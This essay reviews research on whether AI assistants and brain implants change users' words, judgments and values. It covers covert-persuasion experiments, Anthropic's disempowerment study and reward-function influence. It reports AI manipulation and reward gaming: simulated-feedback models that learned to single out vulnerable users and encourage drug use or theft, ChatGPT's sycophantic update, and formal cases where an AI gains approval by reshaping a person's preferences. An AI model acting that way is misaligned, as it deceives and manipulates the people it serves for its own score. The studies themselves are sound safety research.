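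A device can also start a movement before the person does. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies had shortened people's reaction times by stimulating their muscles. When the timing was right for each person, people reacted faster and still felt that they had made the movement themselves. These studies did not involve a BCI, but they are further evidence that people can feel they caused a movement that a device helped to start.

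In all these experiments, the movements served a goal that the person already had. In the cursor experiment, a sign on the screen gave people the goal, and in the others the goal was to press a key, squeeze a ball or move a hand. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would also take credit for a goal that software had chosen for them.

### Whose sentence is it?

In a speech BCI, a sentence can come out wrong even though the user knew exactly what he meant to say. Decoders like Casey Harrell's combine two sources of evidence, the brain signals and the habits of the English language. In simplified form:

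P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words)

The last term comes from the language model. Suppose a man tries to say "I can't come", and his signals fit "can't" three times as well as "can". If the model rates "I can come" as five times as likely as "I can't come", the combined score favours "can" by 5 to 3, and the screen shows the opposite of what he meant. The numbers are invented, but the bias towards common phrases is real, and it is strongest when the signals are unclear. It could therefore matter most to someone who wants to say something unusual.

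Harrell's record shows how a user can keep control of his words. Card and colleagues asked him to rate each sentence strictly, so that "cat" for "cats" counted as a mistake. He used the correction screen on 23,566 sentences and changed 12.7% of the words in them. He can evidently spot small departures from what he meant, at least when asked to look. But about a quarter of his sentences stayed only mostly correct. This is reasonable in conversation, where friends can ask what he meant and correcting every slip would tire him. For a will or a refusal of treatment, he would need to confirm the exact words.

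Harrell's decoder has a target because he has already formed the sentence he is trying to say. Software that completes sentences may not have one, because the user may not have settled on an ending. Suppose he gets as far as "This weekend I'd like to" and the system offers "see my sister". He might accept because it is true, because it is close enough, or because spelling out "be left alone" would take another minute, and the finished sentence would look the same in each case.

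A sentence can reasonably be counted as the user's own statement if it matches what he was trying to say, or if he read it, could easily have rejected it, and let it stand. For the second condition, the effort of rejecting a sentence matters as much as the quality of the prediction. If a system accepts a suggestion at a glance but requires letter-by-letter correction, the user's approval is weak evidence of what he wanted to say. The cursor experiments suggest further caution, because a sentence that roughly achieves his aim may feel like his own even if he would have put it differently.

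Bradford Smith, who posts replies that Grok has drafted, is further along the same scale. The chatbot may supply the idea as well as the words, as it did with the bouquet of carrots. He reads the drafts, chooses among them and takes responsibility for what he posts, so the posts are his statements. But they may not express what he would have thought without the drafts. The same is true of people without implants who send a chatbot's drafts.

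## Do AI assistants already change people's values?

Several recent experiments found that a chatbot instructed to persuade can shift people's moral judgments and political attitudes within minutes. None of them shows that everyday use of an ordinary assistant changes what people consider important. The best test of covert persuasion in everyday use found almost no effect.

A chatbot can change someone's judgment without changing their values. Suppose a woman thinks a manager did wrong by promoting his nephew, then judges him less harshly after a chatbot suggests that nobody else may have wanted the job. She may care about fairness as much as ever and have simply considered a new possibility, or fairness may now matter less to her. Researchers who record only her opinion of the manager can't tell which happened, because it would be the same either way.

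### Twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that takes sides

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closest to testing whether AI assistants change people's values. They set up one copy of GPT-4o to reason from rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and another to judge every act by its effect on overall well-being. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and after each discussion judged whether the act was appropriate. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

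In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the better outcome, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other half, the act does more harm than good, so it is wrong by both standards. Comparing a person's answers to the two halves gives separate scores for rule-based and outcome-based thinking, so researchers can detect when someone becomes more attached to rules without caring less about outcomes.

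Each chatbot raised the score that matched its theory. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the outcome-based one, which are large by the usual conventions. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants had kept about 72% of their gain in rule-based thinking and 81% of their gain in outcome-based thinking.

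Lyu and colleagues conclude that the outcome-based shift was stable and the rule-based one was not, because only the fall in the rule-based score was statistically significant. But the two scores fell by similar amounts, 0.16 and 0.23 on the same scale, and the sample is too small for that difference to show that one shift lasts longer than the other.

The immediate result partly reflects people taking advice, since they judged each dilemma just after hearing the chatbot's view of it. The two-week result is more interesting because no chatbot was present. Practice can't explain it, since both groups had seen the same dilemmas equally often, but memory might. A participant who remembered the chatbot talking her out of one particular sacrifice could repeat that answer without having changed her general outlook. The researchers think two weeks is long enough to limit the effect of memory, and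 they call the change "deep internalization". New dilemmas in the final session would have tested that claim much better.

The second experiment, with 274 American participants, did include new cases. Some participants judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with them, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking and 0.75 lower on outcome-based thinking, so the shift was less selective than in the first experiment. The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome-based thinking by 0.67 standard deviations.

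Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss. The rule-based chatbot seemed to make people less willing to vote for each of them, through its effect on their rule-based scores. They included abortion rights and a near-total ban on private guns, but also the death penalty and the torture of terrorists, so the shift was not to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who care more about rules hesitate to approve anything that might break one, so they prefer to leave the law as it is. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind on support for any policy.

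These policy results are indirect effects, which researchers calculate by multiplying two numbers. For the abortion policy, the rule-based chatbot raised the rule-based score by 0.63 units, and people who scored one unit higher agreed with the policy about 0.83 points less on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the two gives a 0.52-point drop in agreement. The first number is a causal estimate because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, but the second is only a correlation. A devout participant might score high on rules and oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Participants also rated the policies right after the dilemmas, so the ratings don't show whether any political effect would last a week.

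### Five minutes about a teacher with a ruler

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful.

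After rating four of the events, participants discussed each with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot was given their rating and secret instructions to change it. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for a stricter view if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. After rating each of the other four events, participants chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated the event again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated all eight again about two weeks later.

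| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot argued for a stricter view** (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| **Chatbot argued for leniency** (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| **Neutral chat** (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate changes were therefore a rise of 1.25 points and a fall of 0.50. These raw figures are safer to rely on than the paper's effect sizes, which are hard to reconcile with them. For the stricter ratings, Teng and colleagues report a standardised effect of 1.58 after the chat and 2.27 two weeks later, although the figure in the abstract is 2.07. Applying the usual formula to the published means and standard deviations gives about 0.95 both times. The ratings barely changed over the two weeks, and the change was not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger.

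A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where many would have gone anyway. Someone who gives an event an 8 on an irritable day will probably give it less next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the average rating is *m* and two ratings of the same event correlate at *r*, then people who first gave it *x* will on average give it

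*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

the second time. The participants' average first rating was about 6. If *r* were 0.7, which is only a guess, events that started at 7.48 would fall to 7.04 with no persuasion at all, and events that started at 3.19 would rise to 4.03. That would account for about two-thirds of the fall over two weeks and more than half of the rise. The neutral chats can't rule this out on average, because their ratings started near the middle, where falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones cancel out.

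Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral-chat events into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five-minute chat, but the ratings the chatbot argued about did, so the immediate effect is probably real. The evidence is stronger for the stricter ratings than for the lenient ones, where the result only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

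The two-week result is weaker evidence of persuasion. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high ratings from the neutral chats fell significantly, although nobody had argued about them, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered barely changed. The researchers see this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But high ratings may fall over time without any argument, and the chatbot may only have made them fall sooner. To test this, the researchers would need to take events with similar first ratings and compare the total change by the follow-up in the two kinds of chat, which they don't report. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, also had chatbots argue against people's starting views, and they warn that the overall before-and-after change in such a design is not a clean measure of persuasion.

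Thinking longer about an event might soften an extreme opinion even if nobody argues for a side. People who discussed the teacher spent five minutes thinking about what he did, unlike those who discussed neutral topics such as pets, so this could also explain the result. A chatbot that discussed the same events without pushing a view would have been a better comparison.

The paper also says participants were unaware of the influence. The researchers inferred this because participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. But people can find a chatbot likeable and convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been more informative.

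Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Those ratings changed much less consistently, possibly because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only the immorality ratings. If people had come to care more about protecting students from teachers with rulers, one might expect them to also want the teacher punished more. The experiment is decent evidence that a chatbot can quickly change how people judge a case, but weak evidence for the "lasting changes in human moral values" in the paper's title.

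It is also unclear whether chatbots are better than people at changing someone's moral judgments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after an AI's counterargument, and contrasts this with earlier findings that people give others' advice a weight of only 20% to 30%. The first figure is the share of people who switched, while the second is how far people move toward advice on average. If 30% of people fully adopt the adviser's view and the rest don't move, the average movement is 30%, which is about normal for advice. The experiment also had no group that heard the counterargument from a human, so it did not test whether the AI was more persuasive.

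### Writing with a biased assistant

Assistants can also influence people without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

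Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point more in favour of testing than those of people who wrote alone.

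Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and that had less effect than the suggestions did, so information alone doesn't explain the shift. Accepting the AI's words doesn't explain it either, because opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who never accepted a suggestion. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

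The second experiment had a stronger design, because the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards the views in its suggestions, while those of people who wrote alone did not. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

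The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, and neither made a difference. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the team, says "nothing helped." Those who learned of the bias afterwards may have reconsidered and decided that they agreed with their new opinion, which would be something like endorsement. Or they may have been unable to undo an influence that they didn't believe had affected them. A survey taken minutes later can't distinguish between these explanations, and the experiments didn't test whether the new opinions lasted.

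Warnings worked much better in conversation. Orchinik and Rand told some of their 3,208 participants that a language model can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side of an issue. The participants then discussed political topics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect.

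*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments on a different task, in which an AI helped people classify things. Warned participants were less likely to repeat the AI's systematic mistakes when working alone. But in one experiment, they still followed its wrong suggestions while it was helping.

The difference may arise because people in a debate can be suspicious of the other side's arguments, while people writing an essay feel they are making their own argument. This is a guess, since the experiments also used different models and topics. Researchers could test it by giving the same warning in both settings.

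People's existing values can also limit persuasion. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 Americans how much the US should spend on defence, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. All the chatbots used the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour higher spending and another to favour lower spending. On average, people who talked to these two moved in the direction of the framing. Yet about a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts resisted it and held more firmly to their original view. So did more than half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases.

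These people seem to have judged the chatbot by their values and kept those values. The finding is tentative because the study was exploratory and 178 of its 514 recruits dropped out. But it shows why an average shift in opinion isn't necessarily a shift in values.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss or write about it. Ordinary users choose their own topics, and few choose one like fracking. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this difference matters.

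Researchers built a working assistant with web search and voice input, and had people use it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups. The first group kept the normal assistant. The second had an assistant that secretly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third kept the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

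Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the five-point scale that people used, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points.

Part of the gap arose because the topic rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Late in the experiment, the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The covert instruction raised the share of users who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divided the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 to estimate the effect on the users it reached. The result, about 0.07, is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

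The covert arguments were also brief. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though it tried to persuade them in more than twice as many conversations.

Some of the remaining difference may be because the covert effect faded. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a covert argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among users who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after adjusting for who received the message, both well below 0.36. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this result as causal, because users' own behaviour determined who was in that group.

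The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. These differences were only about 0.1 standard deviations, so most people may have noticed nothing, but they are a reason to doubt the Hong Kong experiment's suggestion that this kind of persuasion goes entirely undetected.

This is the most important result of the past two years against the worry about hidden persuasion. It suggests that the experiments with assigned conversations greatly overstate how much a company could change people's views on one political issue by quietly changing an assistant's instructions. The researchers even chose basic income because they expected attitudes to it to be easy to change, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

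It is weaker evidence about a general moral outlook. Basic income comes up only occasionally, but an assistant that always put rules before outcomes could show that preference in advice about a sick parent, a quarrel with a neighbour or an expense claim. The right comparison would put chatbots like Lyu's two into an app like this one and test the users' values months later.

The experiment also could not detect the effects of a normal assistant, because every group used one. If months of everyday advice had made all 3,160 people slightly more cautious or more concerned with efficiency, the groups would have changed together, and comparing them would not have revealed the change. Measuring that effect would require people who go without an assistant for months, and they are becoming hard to find.

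### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked at what people ask for rather than what they come to believe. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025 for three ways an assistant might disempower someone. Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

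- **Reality distortion:** the assistant leads her to believe that the forest is only scrubland.
- **Value judgment distortion:** she knows what the forest is, but under pressure from the assistant she adopts the view that economic needs should come first.
- **Action distortion:** she still wants to protect the forest, but she lets the assistant write her public comment, and it doesn't say what she thinks.

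The classifiers found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe potential for each of the other two was less common, but still occurred in more than 0.01% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

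When value judgments were involved, users typically asked the assistant to judge someone they knew. They described a partner and asked whether they themselves were in the wrong, and the assistant called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told the user to leave. Users rarely pushed back. This could damage a relationship without changing anyone's values. For example, a man may wrongly conclude that his girlfriend is disloyal while valuing loyalty as much as he did before.

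"Potential" here means that a conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs, judgments or actions, not that it did. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls which drugs a patient can get and largely shapes what the patient understands about her illness. The potential for disempowerment is high even when the doctor behaves perfectly. Similarly, a user who regularly asks an assistant whether he is a good person counts as a moderate case, even if he ignores the answer. The researchers saw only single conversations, which seldom reveal what someone valued beforehand or did next.

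They looked separately for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a romantic message that the assistant wrote and then returned to say "it wasn't me". They found no cases of distorted value judgments in that week's conversations.

That zero is not very reassuring, because the method relied on people showing in the same conversation that something had gone wrong, for example by regretting a judgment. It would miss anyone who, like Marta the bookkeeper, was delighted with her new values.

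The classifiers were also imprecise. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all except those the human rated severe.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Two new Claude models came out shortly before the sharp increase, but the share kept rising gradually over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. People also talked more about personal matters, but the share rose within those topics too.

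The change may partly reflect a shift in who was giving ratings. Suppose that 4 of every 100 rated conversations carry this potential and 20 others are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models eliminate those complaints, the same 4 conversations become 5% of the remaining 80, even though nobody is using the assistant differently. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that users may have become more comfortable discussing their troubles, but they don't settle on one cause.

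Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the pattern suggests people don't dislike being told what to think or do, at least at the time. This matters if companies train assistants on such ratings.

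The pattern changed when there were signs of actual distortion. Users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which their actions or value judgments had apparently gone against their values, often because they already regretted them. But they gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Users can't mark an assistant down for a false belief they still hold.

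## How could augmentation shift values without anyone intending it?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which way to push. Values could also shift without such instruction, through the four routes below. Each starts from an ordinary aim, such as pleasing users, saving them effort or relieving a symptom, and any change in values is a side effect. Researchers have observed early steps of each route, but nobody has yet followed one to a lasting change in values.

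| Route | Observed | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimisation for approval** | Training on users' ratings can make an assistant flatter people and, in simulations, manipulate them. | An assistant gives up some approval now to reshape a user's values and earn more later. |
| **Delegation of judgment** | People adopt an AI's wrong answers to puzzles and feel more confident. | People adopt an AI's priorities and keep them. |
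| **Feedback between user and system** | In some conversations, the risk of false beliefs grows as the user and the assistant build on each other's claims. | Values escalate in the same way over months. |
| **Direct change of mood or reward by an implant** | Stimulation changes mood, and software adjusts stimulation. | Software that adjusts mood gradually changes what the person cares about. |

### Approval from a person the AI can change

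Developers train an AI system to earn a high score, called reward. The rule that assigns the score, called the reward function, usually represents what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that standard methods treat this rule as fixed, although people's preferences change and the AI may help change them.

The model adds the person's "cognitive state" to the situation the AI acts on. This state covers everything that affects how the person rates the AI, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change the world and this state, and the new state affects how the person rates the next action. The AI can therefore get higher ratings by doing what the person wants or by changing what the person wants.

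In one simple example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one an AI system shows him scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, so every later one scores +100. Over three or more rounds, the system gets its highest total by showing him conspiracy theories every time. It therefore converts Bob, even though its designers only asked it to maximise his approval.

The same thing can happen less dramatically. Suppose a man likes reading history in the evenings, and his assistant chooses what to show him. If it finds him good history books, he gives it an approval rating of 6 in each of ten periods. If it steers him towards short videos, he gives it 4 for the first three periods, while he still misses his books, and 9 for the remaining seven.

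- Serving his existing values earns 10 × 6 = 60.
- Reshaping him earns (3 × 4) + (7 × 9) = 75.

A training process that adds up the man's approval as he gives it favours reshaping him. But suppose that, by his original values, each of the last seven periods is worth only 2. Reshaping him then scores 12 for the earlier periods plus 14 for the last seven. The total of 26 is less than half the score for serving him.

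The result depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over *n* periods, serving scores 6*n* and reshaping scores 9*n* − 15, so reshaping scores higher only from the sixth period. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first set after leaving it. If the person's average approval would be higher after the change than the highest average possible before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing the change.

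A shorter horizon would prevent the reshaping in this example, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but erodes trust later, so only a system with a short horizon would favour it.

### Whose values should score the outcome?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score what an AI does to a person whose values can change.

| Values used for scoring | Why it is appealing | What it costs |
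|---|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | They are the one living through that moment. | It can reward reshaping, as in the example. |
| Their final values | People often judge better in hindsight. | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI has a free hand. |
| Their original values | The AI seems to gain nothing by changing them. | It can lock people into values they would have outgrown. |
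| The values they would have had without the AI | It leaves room for natural growth. | The AI can't help them grow further, and it may still influence them in unwanted ways. |
| Their values at each moment, but only if those develop as they would have without the AI | It rules out influence altogether. | The AI may be able to do almost nothing. |
| Their values now, ignoring the future | It removes the incentive for long schemes. | The AI is less capable, and clickbait still pays. |
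| One set of values that someone has judged correct | It works well if the judgment is right. | Someone has to make that judgment. |
| Every set of values they could come to hold, with a veto for each | No version of the person does worse than if the AI had done nothing. | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing. |

Scoring an AI assistant by a person's original values can fail to protect that person from unintended value change. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into writing poetry, and he would come to hate it. The assistant would have changed his values, but it would keep pushing him to write because it would still be scored by his original ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a slower version of the problem, in which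 a system tied to people's past preferences fits them less and less well as they and their society change.

The veto rule has the opposite weakness. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because his two possible selves disagree about everything else. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their analysis already assumes that the designers know every preference the person could have and how each would arise, so better data would not fix this problem or remove the need to decide which preferences should count.

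### What training on approval has produced

The clearest case in a real product is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later.

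In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. When a user in a therapy-style chat wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the models learned to give it. In another version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The models learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

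This targeting matters because reshaping often fails. Suppose the assistant in the history example goes back to finding good books if the man still prefers them after three periods. A failed attempt then scores 12 + 42 = 54. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected score is 54 + 21*p*, which exceeds 60 only if *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income had only a tiny effect, which suggests that few people are so easy to change, at least on that subject. But an assistant that could identify those few would gain by trying only with them, and a study of average users might miss this.

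Another of the simulations comes closer to reshaping users. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and later gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and it changed users' behavior but not their values. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but this produced little more harm than training over one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. These experiments did not show an assistant giving up approval for several periods to earn more later from a person it had changed.

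*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who received flattering advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it, but trusted the assistant more and were more likely to want to use it again. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, so people may have become less willing because they had a more one-sided picture of the conflict, without any change in their values.

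Replacing users' ratings with another judge may not stop training from rewarding an assistant for reshaping people's values. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, software that stands in for human raters during training, on invented conversations. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Training would stop rewarding this reshaping if the judge reliably gave such replies lower scores, or if people's values proved too stable for attempts to reshape them to raise scores.

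### Delegation of judgment

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define AI delegation more strictly than asking a chatbot for information. A person delegates when she bases an important decision on its answer with little checking, comparison or thought of her own. This could change her values in four steps:

1. She asks an assistant what to do about something important, such as a job offer.
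2. She follows its recommendation without weighing the options herself.
3. After many such decisions, her work, home and friendships reflect the assistant's priorities.
4. She comes to care about the life she now has, or gets out of the habit of asking what she would have chosen.

The first step is common. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think the evidence for the second step is uneven, because most studies ask people how willing they are to use AI or how much they use it, without observing their decisions.

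The best evidence for the second step comes from three puzzle experiments with 1,372 people. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let participants consult a chatbot that was secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when they made mistakes. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback on each question did not remove the pattern. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

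Following a usually reliable adviser is sensible, even though it will sometimes lead people into error. The misplaced confidence is more worrying. A choice between a better salary and more time with one's children has no answer key to expose a mistake, so an adviser could sway people more easily than on a puzzle. But people may also defend a value more firmly than a guess about a puzzle, as many did in the experiment on defence spending.

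Some psychological research supports the fourth step. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies showing that after people make a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, which is also when they might ask an assistant. It is less clear whether the same shift happens when software makes the choice for them.

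An assistant might also influence decisions that people make carefully. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) use "System 0" to mean the way AI filters and arranges information before a person starts to deliberate. A retired teacher might ask for ideas for a free month and receive five holidays but no volunteer work. She compares the holidays thoroughly by her own values, but she never considers her wish to be useful. If this happened every year, she might stop thinking of herself as someone who helps. This is theory, and Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that System 0 has not yet been tested directly.

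Relying on an assistant is not necessarily a loss. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars may be no worse off with satellite navigation. Sharma and colleagues use a similar example to argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgment. At the other extreme, they found that some heavily dependent users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

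Delegation can also be reversed. Some of the students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) had stopped judging what AI was doing in their software projects, but started again after teachers relaxed deadlines and taught them how to work with AI. Students who kept or recovered their judgment relied partly on their knowledge of the technologies. This suggests that delegation need not shift people's values if they have the time and knowledge to disagree with the AI, although these students were judging code rather than how to live.

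### Feedback between user and system

In the third route, the user and the assistant adapt to each other. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. A person's beliefs shape her questions, the assistant fits its answers to her, and she trusts the answers and bases her next questions on them. Over time she considers fewer alternatives and becomes more certain, even if she has learned nothing new.

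Cognitive drift is a gradual change in a person's beliefs, interpretations, and how much evidence or confidence they need. Behavioural drift is the matching change in what they do, such as checking less or delegating more. Both are distinct from value drift but could lead to it. A woman who becomes too sure that her brother is cheating her might cut him off, build a life without her family, and eventually care less about family.

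Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may not notice the drift because each step is small and a fluent, agreeable answer feels like confirmation. People are used to learning from others who visibly disagree with them. The paper offers a framework of conjectures and does not test them experimentally.

A simple calculation shows what the loop would need. Let *x* be the strength of someone's leaning. In each conversation, the assistant expresses a view *g* times as strong, and the user moves a fraction *a* of the way towards it:

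*x*_next = *x* + *a*(*g* − 1)*x*

If *a* is 0.05 and *g* is 1.2, the leaning grows by 1% per conversation and doubles after about 70. If the assistant mirrors the user exactly, *g* is 1 and the leaning never grows, though the user may become more certain of it. So agreement alone doesn't strengthen a leaning. The assistant has to exaggerate it or hide reasons that would have weakened it.

Other people can limit the effect. Suppose that between conversations, friends and experience pull the user back by a fraction *b* of the distance to her starting point, *x*₀. If *b* is greater than *a*(*g* − 1), her leaning eventually settles at

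*x*₀ × *b* / (*b* − *a*(*g* − 1))

With *b* at 5%, it settles only 25% above where it started. At 2%, it settles at double its starting level, and at 1% or less, it never settles. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same assistant could have little effect on a sociable person and a large effect on an isolated one.

Real conversations offer some evidence of a loop for beliefs. Among conversations that could have distorted a user's picture of reality, Sharma and colleagues found that the risk usually grew as the conversation continued. Users built on claims that Claude had validated and rarely tested them. In conversations where users asked for moral verdicts, the risk mostly stayed level. That is mild evidence against a fast loop for values, but researchers who see only single conversations can't detect a loop that takes months.

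### What a self-adjusting implant would add

An implant could act on mood directly, without conversation. A closed-loop device would keep adjusting its stimulation to move a mood-related brain signal towards a target while the brain itself changed. If this kept a patient slightly elated for years, the choices she made in that mood could gradually change what she cares about.

The parts of a system that could shift values unintentionally already exist. Brain stimulation can cause elation within a minute, and adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) adjusts its own output. Gutoreva and colleagues say that closed-loop integration of humans and AI is "already operationally real", citing systems that detect brain states and feed them back in real time to support attention. These systems show that a loop can run, but not whether it changes the user's values.

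An implant would expose a person to its influence more constantly than an assistant does, because it could act thousands of times a day, including when she has not asked for anything. It could also use signals she doesn't know she is giving, like the brain rhythm that helped predict whether the man with the electrode sleeve would claim a movement as his own. An assistant has to work mainly from what its user types or says, while an implant might detect that a person was open to influence before she knew it herself.

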